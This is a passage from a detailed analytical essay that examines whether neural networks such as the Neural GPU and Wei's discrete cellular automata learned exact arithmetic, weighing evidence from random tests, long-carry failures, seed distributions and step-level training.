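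Nearly correct networks also make it more likely that a search will select one that passed its tests by chance. A network that gets 1% of random problems wrong has a 37% chance of passing 100 of them without an error, so several of a few dozen such networks would look perfect. Kaiser and Sutskever don't describe a separate set of problems for choosing the best run. They also don't report how many problems they tested, so readers can't calculate an upper limit on the error rate from their 100% score.

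But luck can hide only a low error rate. A network that fails on 10% of problems would pass 100 of them about once in 38,000 attempts, so if the tests had at least 100 problems, the selected networks were very good on inputs of that kind. Selection also doesn't explain the lead over the stack-RNN, which had 729 attempts of its own. Later work suggests that learning multiplication doesn't require this much selection. Wei trained a neural cellular automaton with 321 parameters that multiplied correctly up to 4,096 bits, and all ten seeds succeeded, although its grid starts with the partial products already in place.

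Kaiser and Sutskever also found that they could compensate for weaker models by averaging the outputs of five models, which almost always generalized perfectly on binary tasks. Averaging helps only if the models make mistakes in different places, so that the correct scores outweigh the wrong ones at each position. This suggests that the errors on long random problems were mostly specific to individual models, and that the models shared a largely correct procedure. I think this is the best evidence in the paper that the less successful runs had also learned something close to the algorithm. But averaging can't remove a mistake that all five models share, and random tests won't reveal one if the inputs that cause it are rare.

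### From no errors to an algorithm

The argument for this view is that the network was trained only on numbers of up to 20 bits, so it can't have memorized the answers at 2,000 bits. A rule that worked only at the training lengths would also have failed there. Since the network made no errors on any problem it was given, the simplest explanation is that its shared rule carries out an algorithm for addition or multiplication. If so, it should also be right on all the problems that nobody tried.

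That last step depends on the tests sampling every kind of input on which a wrong rule could produce errors, a premise Kaiser and Sutskever don't state. They tested variation in length very thoroughly, but numbers of the same length can also differ in their pattern of digits, and random numbers rarely contain extreme patterns.

Price and colleagues, who included Sutskever, held that a network had learned the "true" algorithm only if it was right on all conceivable inputs, including those that hardly ever occur in the training data. They also noted that there was no formal reason to expect success on inputs drawn from a different distribution. Statistical learning theory links training error to test error on the assumption that both sets of examples come from the same distribution, so it could not have predicted the success at 2,000 bits and does not justify extending that success to other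 inputs.

In *Exact Learning of Arithmetic with Differentiable Agents*, Papazov, D'Angelo and Flammarion (2025) apply the same standard, which they call exact learning, a term they take from the computer scientist Dana Angluin. They measure progress towards it in two ways. Probabilistic length generalization is the greatest length at which a model makes no errors on ten random pairs of numbers, five of exactly that length and five of at most that length. Robust length generalization also requires correct answers on every pair of numbers made of one repeated digit, such as 1111 + 1111. They credit the Neural GPU with at least 2,000 bits on the first measure and far fewer on the second.

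Testing longer numbers would not show that the network is correct at every length. Papazov and colleagues prove that no general procedure can take two programs of the kind they study and return a length up to which agreement guarantees agreement on all inputs. A proof may still exist for a particular program, but it has to use the program's structure and not only its answers.

Kaiser and Sutskever offered little evidence of that kind for arithmetic. The only mechanism they describe from their video is how data moves in the duplication task, so the case that the Neural GPU learned arithmetic rests on its outputs. Joulin and Mikolov had gone further with one of their stack-RNNs, in which they identified a stack that switches between two values depending on whether there is a carry.

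*Recent Advances in Neural Program Synthesis* (2018), a review of networks that learn programs, notes that the Neural GPU received great praise and asks whether some corner case could make it fail at thousand-digit addition. Price and colleagues had already found such a case in long carries, which random numbers almost never produce.

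## The view that it learned to carry only over short distances

The adders that Price and colleagues trained got more than 99% of random 100-digit sums completely right, but they failed much more often on structured inputs, which are test problems chosen for their pattern. The binary adders typically got the sum wrong when a carry had to travel more than about 20 places. On this view, the networks learned a procedure that works when every carry is short, as nearly all carries in random numbers are.

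### Sums that depend on one long carry

To test carrying, Price and colleagues drew random pairs of numbers that add up to either b^k or b^k − 1, where b is the base (2 or 10) and k sets the length. Two binary examples with k = 5 illustrate the test:

- 01011 + 10101 = 100000, or 11 + 21 = 32
- 01011 + 10100 = 011111, or 11 + 20 = 31

In the first sum, position 0 generates a carry and the other four positions propagate it to the top. In the second, all five positions would propagate a carry, but none starts. The two problems differ only in the lowest input bit, but their answers differ in all six digits. Above position 0 their columns are identical, so a network can get both answers right only if information from the lowest column reaches every other column. The chain in a sum to b^k is at most k − 1 places long, and it is shorter when both numbers end in zeros.

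In decimal addition, a column also passes on an incoming carry when its two digits add up to 9. For example, 382 + 618 = 1000 needs a carry through the tens and hundreds, while 382 + 617 = 999 has no carry.

The binary adders failed once a carry had to travel more than 20 places, and the decimal adders stopped working reliably after about 6. Carries of these lengths are about equally rare in random numbers. Half of all random binary columns propagate a carry, so a carry travels at least k places with probability 2^−k, which is about one in a million for 20 places. A tenth of random decimal columns propagate a carry, so the probability that a decimal carry travels at least 6 places is also one in a million.

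Bringing matching digits together is unlikely to be the main problem. The same networks add random 100-digit numbers correctly, so they can move digits much farther than 20 places. The structured sums differ from the random ones in how far a carry has to go.

Price and colleagues tried to fix this by adding "hard" training examples with long carries, but their training numbers had only 20 digits, so no carry could travel further than that. The resulting networks usually handled carries of length 20 but usually failed at length 30. Reaching 20 places instead of 6 would be a large improvement for a decimal adder, but there would be almost no improvement for a binary adder, because the ordinary binary networks already reached about that far.

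I think this result is the strongest evidence against the claim that the network learned the algorithm. Networks of this kind can generalize from 20-digit numbers to numbers a hundred times as long without an error, yet these networks could not generalize from a carry of 20 places to one of 30. For the hand-written adding rule, both are the same kind of extension, because a longer carry only requires repeating the same local step more times.

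### One design, 1,121 seeds

Kaiser and Sutskever found that a few runs in a large search do much better than the rest. To see whether the same holds for carrying, Price and colleagues trained a decimal adder from 1,121 different seeds. For each model they recorded the carry threshold, the length at which its error rate passes 50%. Kaiser and Price's instructions for the code list 128 maps and up to 100,000 training steps for tests of this kind, so these networks were not small by the first paper's standards.

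| Carry threshold | Share of models | Number of models |
|---|---|---|
| 7 to 9 places | 94% | about 1,054 |
| At least 33 places | 5% to 5.5% | about 56 to 62 |
| At least 52 places | 1% | about 11 |
| 112 places | best model | 1 |

(The paper gives the share above 33 as 5.5% in one sentence and 5% in the next.) The typical threshold of 7 to 9 is slightly higher than the 6 places mentioned earlier because it marks where a model becomes wrong more often than right, rather than where it first becomes unreliable.

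All but around six of the models, about half a percent, fall into two separate groups. Someone who trained a single decimal adder would almost certainly get one from the large group, and would have no reason to suspect from random tests that a model trained from another seed could carry four times as far.

Within the small group, longer thresholds are rarer, and Price and colleagues thought the decline roughly followed a power law. In a power law, the share of models with a threshold of at least L places is proportional to 1/L^a for some fixed exponent a, so doubling L always divides the share by the same factor. From this they estimated that it would take about 200 million training runs to find a network that could carry across 1,000 digits. They presented this as a rough extrapolation and a reason not to rely on trying more seeds.

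The estimate is even rougher than they suggest. The reader can redo it from the published figures. The share falls from 5% to 1% between 33 and 52 places, which gives

a = ln(5%/1%) / ln(52/33) ≈ 3.5

At 1,000 places, the share is then 1% × (52/1000)^3.5, or about one model in 3.5 million. Using the best model (one in 1,121 at 112 places) instead of the middle point gives about one in 1.5 million. The exponent would need to be close to 5 to give one in 200 million. Price and colleagues may have fitted a curve to all the thresholds in the small group, which could be steeper than a line through the few figures they quote. Even so, two reasonable ways of drawing the line give estimates that differ by a factor of fifty or more.

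The extrapolation depends far more on the shape of the curve than on its slope. An exponential curve, in which each additional place cuts the share by a fixed percentage, also passes through the figures for 33 and 52 places, but it implies that reaching 1,000 places would take around 10^37 runs. It predicts only 0.07 models at 112 places or more, where the study found one, so the data slightly favour the power law. However, that preference rests on a single network. The whole extrapolation is based on about 60 networks and extends to nine times the longest threshold anyone observed.

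So the figure of 200 million is weak evidence. The distribution is much better evidence, because more than a thousand runs support the finding that most seeds stop below 10 places.

### Failures in multiplication

Price and colleagues found similar problems in a network that multiplied random 100-digit decimal numbers with less than 1% error. It failed much more often on pairs of numbers whose product is b^100 or b^100 − 1 than on random pairs.

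Small cases show why such products are hard. In 8 × 125 = 1000, the column sums from the highest place down are 8, 16 and 40. The 40 leaves a 0 and carries 4, which turns 16 into 20. The 20 leaves another 0 and carries 2, which turns 8 into 10. In 27 × 37 = 999, the column sums are 6, 35 and 49. The 49 already ends in 9, and the carries turn 35 into 39 and 6 into 9. In a product of 100 digits, an error in one carry can corrupt a long run of zeros or nines.

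However, these products don't test carrying alone. The product 10^100 can also come from 10^50 × 10^50, where each factor is a 1 followed by zeros and nothing carries. Price and colleagues describe the test inputs as very symmetric, with demanding carries, so a high error rate on the mixture doesn't show how much each property contributed.

They also found a failure that doesn't involve carrying. The multiplier could compute 2 × 2 but could fail when each digit had 99 zeros in front of it. In one of their examples, 2 × 1 with the same padding, the correct answer is 199 zeros followed by a 2. The network instead output 144 zeros, a block of stray digits starting with 0176666 and ending with 885, 40 more zeros, and then 07. The last digit was wrong, but most of the wrong digits were about 40 places further left, where there was nothing to compute.

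The size of the answer doesn't explain which problems the network got wrong. With the same padding, it got 3 × 3 and 3 × 5 right, although 15 has more digits than 2. Price and colleagues tested one trained model on all 100 pairs of single digits, and it failed on 38.

Leading zeros and long carries are both extremely rare in random numbers, but they cause different kinds of errors. Models trained from different seeds failed on different problems padded with leading zeros, so Price and colleagues infer that averaging several models would remove these errors, just as Kaiser and Sutskever had improved results on random problems by averaging five models.

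Averaging would help little with long carries, because the models consistently failed on them together. If 5.5% of decimal adders can carry across 33 places or more, as the seed study suggests, a random group of five will contain at least three such models only about once in 650 draws.

This difference suggests that the errors on padded problems came from accidents of individual training runs, while the errors on long carries came from something the runs had in common. That could be the architecture, the training data or both, and the pattern alone doesn't show which. Either way, the success of averaging in the 2015 paper, which was good evidence for a largely correct shared procedure, doesn't extend to long carries.

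### Larger networks and easier bases first

The same paper that reported these failures also made the Neural GPU considerably more capable, most notably at long decimal multiplication. Success there depended on both the number of maps and the bases in which the network practised before it reached base 10:

| Order of bases in training | 128 maps | 256 maps | 512 maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 only | Fails | Fails | Struggles |
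| 2, then 10 | Fails | Struggles | Struggles |
| 2, then 5, then 10 | Struggles | Works | Works |
| 2, then 4, then 10 | Works | Works | Works |

Network size and curriculum can partly substitute for each other. Using base 4 instead of base 5 as the middle stage helped about as much as doubling the network from 128 to 256 maps. A base-4 digit is exactly two bits, which may make it easier for the network to reuse a rule learned in binary, though Price and colleagues don't test this explanation.

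When Price and colleagues trained networks on this task only in base 10, those with 128 and 256 maps could not fit even the training examples. The one with 512 maps fit them but failed on longer numbers. The researchers suspect that additional parameters mainly make the training problem easier to solve. Larger networks also needed more memory, and one with 128 maps already exceeded the 12 gigabytes on their graphics card. They therefore moved intermediate values to the computer's main memory and trained on fewer examples at a time.

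Curricula mattered for other tasks too. The network could not learn to multiply three binary numbers directly. When it trained on two numbers first and then three, it fitted the training data but got every longer test problem wrong. It did better when each training problem had a random number of terms. Price and colleagues also trained a network on binary expressions of 41 symbols that mixed addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. It got 30% of expressions of 201 symbols completely right, which is impressive given that they are nearly five times as long as the training expressions and much harder than a single sum.

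None of this repaired the failures on structured inputs. Better curricula had made it possible to train a multiplier that was nearly perfect on random decimal numbers of up to 100 digits, but that same multiplier failed on padded single digits. Of the decimal adders, which had 128 maps, 94% still stopped carrying at 7 to 9 places. Price and colleagues give the distribution of carry thresholds for only one design, so 256 or 512 maps might increase the share of models that carry over long distances. Their improvements were aimed at accuracy on random problems, and training for that does little to make a model carry further.

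### The comparison with adversarial examples

Price and colleagues conclude that their models "fail to learn the 'true algorithm' as well as we've hoped". They add that the field needs more research into methods that generalize much better. In the abstract that OpenAI published in November 2016, they compare the failures to adversarial examples, which are inputs, usually images, that look almost the same as ordinary ones but make a neural network give a wrong answer. A system that had fully learned what a dog looks like should not misidentify one because of a change that people can barely see.

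The comparison works well for the padded products. Zeros in front of a number don't change its value, and a faint pattern laid over a photograph doesn't change what it shows, but in both cases the network's answer changes.

Losing a long carry is closer to the opposite of the image classifier's error, which is being too sensitive to a small change in the input. The problems 01011 + 10101 and 01011 + 10100 differ in one bit, but the right answer changes completely. A network that loses the carry is not sensitive enough to that bit.

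Researchers also usually construct adversarial images by searching for a change that fools a particular network, whereas anyone who understands addition can write down a sum with a long carry without seeing the network, and most of the models will get that same sum wrong. Long carries are part of ordinary addition, and a correct procedure handles them without any special steps. Failing on them is therefore stronger evidence that a model hasn't learned addition than failing on an adversarial image is that it hasn't learned to recognize dogs.

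The 2018 review *Recent Advances in Neural Program Synthesis* took a similar view of the evidence and described the Neural GPU as "more of a mental mathematician than a principled problem solver". This fits the model's good results on ordinary problems and its trouble with long ones. But someone who loses track of a carry while adding in their head usually knows the rule for carrying, so the comparison leaves open whether the Neural GPU applied a correct rule badly or never learned a correct one.

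### What the exceptional seeds can establish

The 60 or so long-carrying adders are the best evidence in the network's defence. Their training numbers had 20 digits, so no carry in training travelled 33 places, let alone 112, yet what they learned from short carries also worked on much longer ones. Someone who needed a threshold of at least 33 places could expect to find a suitable model after about 18 or 20 runs, provided that the tests included long carries. On this defence, the network can learn the rule but usually fails to because training is unreliable.

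The gap between 9 and 33 places supports part of that argument. If all the models had learned the same procedure with varying precision, we would expect their thresholds to be spread more evenly. Instead, the thresholds fall into two separate groups, which suggests that the models from the successful seeds learned a different way of carrying.

Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) found the same kind of split in small transformers, the type of network behind current language models. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, they trained transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40, using hundreds of seeds for each model size. At many sizes the models fell into two groups, one that handled the longer numbers well and one that mostly failed. The groups remained when Zhao and colleagues replaced exact-match accuracy with a continuous measure, the largest loss on any digit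 of the answer, so the split was not simply a result of counting nearly correct sums as wrong.

In their experiments, larger networks were more likely to succeed. No single-layer network managed the longer sums, however wide it was, although such networks were perfect at the training lengths. With three layers, some models suddenly succeeded, and the share that did then rose gradually as the networks grew. If Neural GPUs behave similarly, the 5.5% rate of models that carried over long distances may be specific to the network size that Price and colleagues used, and larger networks might do better.

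*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) suggests why seeds might divide in this way. It follows language models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds each, and finds that some abilities appear abruptly when a model learns the attention patterns that a task needs. Attention determines which parts of the input a model uses at each point. A Neural GPU has no attention, so this explanation can't apply directly. The general idea still transfers, since a run may find or miss a key mechanism even when the training data and settings are the same.

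But a network can carry better without having learned the exact rule. Zhao and colleagues counted a run as successful when it got more than 20% of the longer sums right, and their test numbers were only five digits longer than the training numbers. Their successful group therefore includes many models that had not learned to add reliably. The long-carrying Neural GPUs had not learned to add reliably either. All 1,121 models had a carry threshold, and a network with the exact rule and enough steps would not have one.

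The results for the ordinary adders, at least, don't fit the idea that the models knew the rule and merely made simple random slips, like the person adding in their head. Suppose a network had a fixed chance of losing the carry at each propagating column. For its error rate to reach 50% at 8 columns, that chance would have to be about 8%. A random 100-digit decimal sum contains about five places where a carry crosses a propagating column, so this network would get roughly a third of random sums wrong. The actual networks got fewer than 1% wrong. They must have carried very reliably over one or two columns and much less reliably beyond a certain distance, which looks like a limit in what they had learned.

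The same calculation is less decisive for the best model. A threshold of 112 places would require only about a 0.6% chance of losing the carry at each column, which would make about 3% of random sums wrong. Without that model's error rate on random problems, we can't rule out that it had something close to the right rule and lost the carry only occasionally.

The study also doesn't rule out that more seeds would have produced an exact adder. None of the 1,121 runs did, but the true rate could still be as high as about one in 370, at the 95% confidence level. If an exact adder can be found this way, the power law could not be used to predict what reaching 1,000 digits would require, because a model with the exact rule would not fall on that curve.

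The exceptional seeds refute the strongest version of the short-distance view, that a Neural GPU cannot learn to carry further than its training examples. A weaker version still holds, because ordinary training usually produces a network that carries only a short way, and even a search through more than a thousand seeds found none that carried without limit. Showing that gradient descent can find an exact carry rule would require training a network that carries correctly over any distance.

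## The view that exact carry rules can be learned with discrete values and a suitable layout

On this view, the Neural GPU loses carries because its values are continuous and its two input numbers are placed end to end. The hand-written addition rule uses whole numbers and starts with matching bits in the same cell. Gradient descent can learn exact carry rules after changes to how the cells store values and how the digits are laid out.

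The evidence comes from Freivalds and Liepins and from Wei. In 2017, Freivalds and Liepins changed how the cells store and move values. In two 2026 papers, Wei made the values fully discrete and rearranged the digits. Freivalds and Liepins trained only on answers, as Kaiser and Sutskever had, while Wei trained on the correct result of every step. Much of the case for and against this view depends on that difference.

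### Clipped values and gates that move data

Freivalds and Liepins kept the basic design of the Neural GPU but simplified most of the rest. Their cells form a single row. Each step applies one CGRU instead of two, with the same weights from the beginning of training to the end, so there is no parameter sharing relaxation. Each cell has 96 maps, which gives the row as much storage as the original's four columns of 24. (The network is simpler but not smaller. Its three kernel banks have 3 × 96 × 96 weights each, or about 83,000 in all.)

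An ordinary update gate protects a value from tanh only while the value stays in one cell. Freivalds and Liepins therefore added diagonal gates. They divide the maps into three groups, s¹, s² and s³, and shift two of them before the gate acts:

s̃ = (s¹, s² moved one cell right, s³ moved one cell left)

new s = u ⊙ s̃ + (1 − u) ⊙ c

Here c is the candidate. Where the gate u is 1, a value in s² moves one cell to the right at every step without changing. Plots of a trained multiplier's maps over time showed patterns that slanted in the directions of the gates.

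They also replaced tanh and the sigmoid with hard versions made of straight lines. Hard tanh leaves numbers between −1 and 1 unchanged, raises anything lower to −1, and reduces anything higher to 1. This matters when a network repeats the same step many times. Ten applications of ordinary tanh shrink 0.9 to 0.35, unless larger weights restore it along the way, while hard tanh leaves it at 0.9. If the weights push a value above 1, hard tanh outputs exactly 1, which removes any small error the value had picked up.

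However, this clips values instead of rounding them, so an error in a value of 0.6 persists because nothing moves it towards a permitted value. The network can store a bit exactly by keeping it at one of the limits, but training has to find weights that do so.

The flat ends also cause a problem for training. Beyond the limits, a small change in the input doesn't change the output, so gradient descent gets no signal there, and a unit that sits in the flat part for nearly every input may never recover. Freivalds and Liepins therefore add a saturation cost to the loss. For each input x to a hard function it is

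max(0, |x| − 0.9)

The printed formula has min instead of max, which must be a slip, since min would put no penalty on values beyond the limit. They scale the penalty so that its total is a hundredth of the error loss. It mildly discourages the saturation that makes a value exact, so the method is a compromise between storing bits exactly and being able to learn.

### Faster training, but not an exact multiplier

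On binary multiplication, using the same kind of training set with numbers of up to 20 bits, the improved network needed about 800 training steps to get 99% of output bits right on random 200-bit numbers. Freivalds and Liepins say the original needed 30,000. Each step of the improved network takes more computation because it covers all the training lengths at once, but the network still took much less time to train. It consistently reached 99% in under 15 minutes, while the original reached 90% only in some runs on the same hardware.

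They trained five models and tested them on numbers of up to 2,000 bits, which fill 4,001 symbols. At that length, all five got more than 90% of the output bits right, and two got more than 99%. They claim in the introduction that all the models have less than 1% error on inputs 100 times longer than those in training, but their measurements support this for only two.

Bit accuracy is also a generous measure here. At 99% accuracy, a 4,000-bit product has about 40 wrong bits on average. When Freivalds and Liepins counted an answer as correct only if every bit was right, the best model failed on 19 of 1,024 random problems (about 2%) at the greatest length, and the other models did worse.

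Most of the models also made a few errors on short numbers, including some from the training set. Carries that travel further than any in training can't explain those errors. Freivalds and Liepins write that a network has truly inferred an algorithm only if it works without error at any length, that theirs does not, and that correct generalization is "still an open problem".

Their most useful result for this view is an ablation. With ordinary tanh and sigmoid functions instead of hard ones, the networks fitted the training set easily but generalized poorly to 200 bits. With hard functions but no saturation cost, training was unstable, never reached 100%, and slowly got worse after 6,000 steps. Without diagonal gates, training was slower and less stable. So the hard functions contributed most to generalization, as one would expect if small errors in stored values accumulate over long runs.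 Price and colleagues also measured a benefit from the tanh cutoff, though a smaller one.

The comparison may be unfair to soft functions, because Freivalds and Liepins chose the learning rate and other settings for a network with hard ones. They also tested on random numbers, so the experiments don't show whether the improved network can carry further than 20 places.

### Adding a million bits

In the February 2026 paper, Wei is stricter about near misses, arguing that any accuracy below 100% on a rule without exceptions proves that the model has not learned the rule at all. That seems too strong, because a network could have the right rule and still lose an occasional carry to accumulated error. Wei's remedy, however, is aimed at preventing that kind of loss.

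Wei starts from three conditions that a system must meet to work on inputs of every length. Each cell may read only nearby cells, all cells must follow the same rule at all times, and the states must be discrete, so that small errors disappear instead of adding up. The Neural GPU largely meets the first two, and Wei describes its cutoffs as an early and crude attempt at discreteness.

The resulting architecture, SEAD (Spatiotemporal Evolution with Attractor Dynamics), is a neural cellular automaton whose cells each hold one symbol from a small fixed set. At each step, the network converts the symbols to numbers, and a small convolution scores every possible next symbol for each cell. Each cell then takes the highest-scoring symbol and discards the scores. The run ends when a step changes nothing. The adder has 99 parameters, and Wei trained it on 16-bit numbers in about 24 seconds.

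Wei trains the network on single steps of the automaton. He picks a random state, computes the correct next state with a known rule, and trains the network to give a high probability to the correct symbol in each cell. Because each example is only one step, training doesn't have to send a signal back through a series of discrete choices. Ordinary gradient descent can't do this, since a slight change in the weights usually leaves the highest-scoring symbol the same.

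Wei tested the adder on random sums and on a worst case, 11…1 + 1, in which one carry crosses the whole number. Every answer was correct.

| Length in bits | Steps on random sums | Steps on 11…1 + 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 9 | 17 |
| 256 | 8 | 257 |
| 10,000 | 16 | 10,001 |
| 1,000,000 | 22 | 1,000,001 |

The step counts closely match those of the hand-written rule. That rule needs L steps to add 1 to a row of L ones, and one more step would confirm that nothing changes, for a total of L + 1. On random sums, the longest carry determines the number of steps. In a random million-bit sum, it typically travels about 18 places, so 22 steps is about right.

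The worst case is therefore the important test. A random million-bit sum needs carries no longer than those in a 20-bit worst case, but adding 1 to a million 1s (11…1 + 1) needs a carry that travels more than 60,000 times as far as any in training. The best decimal Neural GPU managed a carry of 112 places.

Success on a single pattern is stronger evidence for this automaton than it would be for a continuous network, which might fail on another pattern of the same length. A cell has a fixed set of symbols and a fixed neighbourhood, so its rule amounts to a finite table. If every entry is right, the automaton is right at every length. The random sums use the common entries many times, and the worst case confirms that a million repetitions add no error. Wei does not report checking every entry, which would have proved the automaton correct.

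### Multiplication on a grid of partial products

In March 2026, Wei applied the same approach to binary multiplication. The automaton runs on the grid of partial products from the first section. The products move diagonally into column 0, where the remainder-and-carry rule adds them.

Wei illustrates the rule with 5 × 7 (101 × 111 in binary) on a grid of six rows and three columns. The table shows each column of the grid as a string with the highest place on the left.

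| | Column 2 | Column 1 | Column 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 000101 | 000101 | 000101 |
| Step 1 | 000000 | 001010 | 001111 |
| Step 2 | 000000 | 000000 | 011211 |
| Step 3 | 000000 | 000000 | 012011 |
| Step 4 | 000000 | 000000 | 020011 |
| Step 5 | 000000 | 000000 | 100011 |

After two steps, all the products have reached column 0, and two of them have landed in the same place and produced a 2. The rest is ordinary addition. The carry from the 2 passes through two places that hold a 1 and becomes the top digit of 100011, which is 35. A sixth step changes nothing, and the automaton stops.

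The network that learns this rule takes as input the value v of each cell in a 3 × 3 block, along with cos(πv), which is 1 if v is even and −1 if v is odd. The input therefore already contains the result of "mod 2", an important part of the carry rule. Sixteen hidden units combine these numbers, and an output unit gives the change to the middle cell. The network has 321 parameters. Positions outside the grid count as −1, so the inputs for a cell in column 0 indicate the edge beside it, and the shared rule can handle carries only in that column.

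After each step, Wei rounds every cell to the nearest whole number and replaces negative numbers with 0. Outputs of 0.93 and 1.08 both become 1, so rounding removes any error smaller than one half before the next step.

For training, Wei draws two numbers of 2 to 6 bits, runs the correct rule for a random number of steps, and has the network predict the state one step later. The number of steps can reach 4n, well past the point where most products are complete, so many examples show a finished grid. These examples train the network directly to leave a finished answer unchanged, which Neural GPU training never does. Training took 15 seconds. The network then multiplied every test pair correctly at lengths up to 4,096 bits. But the pairs were random, with 50 at each length above 16 bits, and included no worst case like the one in the addition paper.

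Even for this simple rule, larger networks succeeded more often. All ten seeds produced a correct multiplier with 321 or 641 parameters, compared with nine with 161 parameters and three with 81. Of the seven failures at 81 parameters, five put carries in the wrong place, and in the other two the values gradually decayed. The one failure at 161 parameters also misplaced carries. Rounding does not correct a misplaced carry, because the error is a whole unit. Small networks thus got the carry wrong most often, even when training supplied the correct next value for every cell.

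Wei also gave the same grid, one-step examples and rounding to five other networks. Three were transformers, which let every cell draw on every other cell and differed in how they encoded position. One was Mamba, which reads the cells in sequence and keeps a running memory, and one was a small network that reads a single cell at a time. According to Wei, all five predicted single steps with 100% accuracy but fell to 0% on longer numbers when they had to run repeatedly. (This can't be quite right for the single-cell network, since the next value depends on neighbours it never reads.)

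According to Wei, a transformer spreads its attention over all the cells, so its behaviour shifts as the grid grows, while Mamba has to flatten the grid into a line, which separates cells that were neighbours. For a cellular automaton, a bigger grid only contains more 3 × 3 blocks. Rounding alone is therefore not enough for exact arithmetic, because the learned rule also has to stay the same when the grid grows.

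Neither of Wei's papers reports running the same automaton without rounding. The ablation by Freivalds and Liepins is still the best evidence for the effect of changing only how cells store values.

### How much the layout contributes

Aligning the two numbers changes the layout less than Wei's grid does, and in experiments by Price and colleagues it helped addition but hurt multiplication. They had suspected that having to move data one cell at a time hinders the Neural GPU, but adding an attention mechanism that could shift whole blocks of data to places chosen by the model had brought no improvement. They concluded that making data easier to move would not necessarily help on every problem.

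Their result fits Wei's view for addition and partly fits it for multiplication. In multiplication, n² pairs of bits must be combined, and Wei's grid lines up all of them, while alignment lines up only n.

But each cell in Wei's grid starts with a product of two bits, so all the multiplying is done before the network takes its first step. For two 4,096-bit numbers, an outside program computes almost 17 million products and puts each in its proper cell. The network only had to learn to add up many shifted numbers, which is the part of long multiplication where carries occur. Kaiser and Sutskever's networks started from the digits alone and had to learn the rest of multiplication too. They also needed less computation, which grows with n² for a Neural GPU and with n³ for Wei's grid.

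The million-bit adder also had an easier layout. Each position has both of its input bits from the start, an aligned format that Kaiser and Sutskever had passed over for a harder one. This difference matters less for comparing how well the networks carry, because the Neural GPUs that failed on long carries could already bring matching digits together across 100 places. They lacked the ability to carry over long distances, which Wei's adder has. However, a network that has to learn both alignment and carrying may learn each less well, and no one has trained Wei's automaton on numbers laid end to end.

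Other experiments also suggest that layout matters in practice. Zhechev and Walas found that an 8-bit adder learned with all ten seeds when the two numbers were in adjacent columns, but with none within 20,000 training steps when they shared one column.

The way digits are written can determine whether a network learns to multiply. Freivalds and Liepins could not train their network on decimal multiplication in its usual form, although it learned base 4 reliably with 192 maps. It succeeded when they wrote each decimal digit as four bits and marked where each digit began. They trained it on numbers of only five decimal digits, and two of five models had less than 1% error at 50 digits. Price and colleagues had needed to train on bases 2 and 4 first for the same task. The binary form makes the input four times as long and the computation sixteen times as large.

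### Correct steps against correct answers

The main objection to Wei's results is that the training data contain the rule. To produce even one example, Wei needs a program that already carries correctly, which generates the intermediate states and the right continuation for each. This leaves the network very little to learn. In column 0, the next value depends on the cell's own value, the value one place lower and whether a product arrives. No value exceeds 3, so there are at most 4 × 4 × 2 = 32 cases. In the other columns, a cell only has to copy its diagonal neighbour.

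Hou and colleagues trained transformers on the state transitions of a Turing machine, an idealized computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape. In 2025, Papazov and colleagues made the same objection to this work, writing that a transformer given that much information "merely needs to memorize the given algorithm". The criticism applies at least as well to Wei's automata.

Wei concedes part of this in the addition paper. The short training times depend on an oracle that gives the correct single steps. With data on whole runs only, training might have to trace errors back through all the steps, which Wei expects to take about as much computation as training a recurrent network. Even with that computation, most of the adders that Price and colleagues trained this way still lost long carries. Such training would also have to omit or approximate the rounding, since rounding blocks the error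 signal.

The objection limits what Wei's experiments can prove, but they are still informative. The million-bit adder refutes the idea that any learned local rule must eventually lose a carry. The failures of the smaller multipliers and the other architectures also suggest that networks don't automatically learn to copy a known rule well enough to repeat it thousands of times. But the Neural GPU dispute is about whether a network can find the rule from sums and their answers, and Wei's experiments didn't test that.

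In their 2026 experiments, Papazov and colleagues give the learner more than the answer but less than every step in full. It has the record of an expert program's reads, writes and moves, but not the program's internal state. The only symbols for binary addition are 0, 1, the plus sign and a blank, so the expert has little room to write down that a carry is pending. The learner presumably has to infer from the expert's behaviour that there is something to remember.

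It managed this from 25 recorded additions of numbers with at most three bits. Ordinary recurrent networks trained in the same way also generalized to extreme lengths on binary arithmetic, so the success doesn't depend on one special model. Papazov and colleagues then extracted a finite table of states and actions from the trained models and proved that it follows the expert's algorithm exactly. (For the neural networks themselves the proof needs further assumptions, which they support with measurements.)

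For carrying, the proof matters more than the tests, because in the repeated-digit sums either every column generates a carry or none does, so no carry ever has to cross a propagating column. However, the learner visits one cell at a time and keeps the carry in its own memory, unlike a row of cells that must pass the carry along.

In *Emergent Models*, Bocchese, Giacobbo and colleagues (2026) trained discrete cellular automata on final answers alone. They could not use gradients, so they evolved the automata, keeping and varying the best of 40,000 candidates in each generation. From inputs up to 30, the automata learned several functions of one number, such as 2x and the remainder of x after division by 4, and then computed them exactly for inputs up to 1,000. They failed to learn to multiply two numbers, getting less than 20% of the training problems and less than 10% of the test problems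 right. Bocchese and colleagues can't tell whether the search, the encoding or the automaton caused the failure. They also represent a number by the position of a marked cell instead of by binary digits, so their tasks involve no carrying. The failure is therefore evidence that discrete rules are hard to find from final answers, but it isn't evidence about carry rules in particular.

| Work | What training provides | Values between steps | Outcome |
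|---|---|---|---|
| Freivalds and Liepins | Final answers | Continuous, clipped | Best multiplier wrong on about 2% of random 2,000-bit problems |
| Bocchese and colleagues | Final answers | Discrete | Exact on some functions of one number, fails at multiplication |
| Papazov and colleagues | An expert's visible actions | Discrete symbols, continuous memory | Addition correct to 5,000 bits, extracted rule proved exact |
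| Wei, addition | The correct next state | Discrete | Correct to 1,000,000 bits, including the longest carry |
| Wei, multiplication | The correct next state | Discrete | Correct on random pairs to 4,096 bits |

Automata that get more help in training are more reliable. Discrete cells alone do not explain the difference, because the automata of Bocchese and colleagues were as discrete as Wei's. The closest attempt to learn a carry from answers alone in a modern cellular automaton, the 8-bit adder of Zhechev and Walas, uses continuous values. It is almost perfect within the number of steps used in training, but most of the models they ran for longer lost most of their correct answers. No one has yet reported a row of discrete cells that learned binary addition from sums and answers alone and can carry over any distance.

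## What success on random numbers can show

Kaiser and Sutskever's best networks made no errors on random 2,000-bit numbers, while most of the binary adders that Price and colleagues trained lost carries that ran more than about 20 places. The same network could produce both results, because adding random numbers rarely produces a very long carry, even when the numbers are very long.

### How often a long carry occurs

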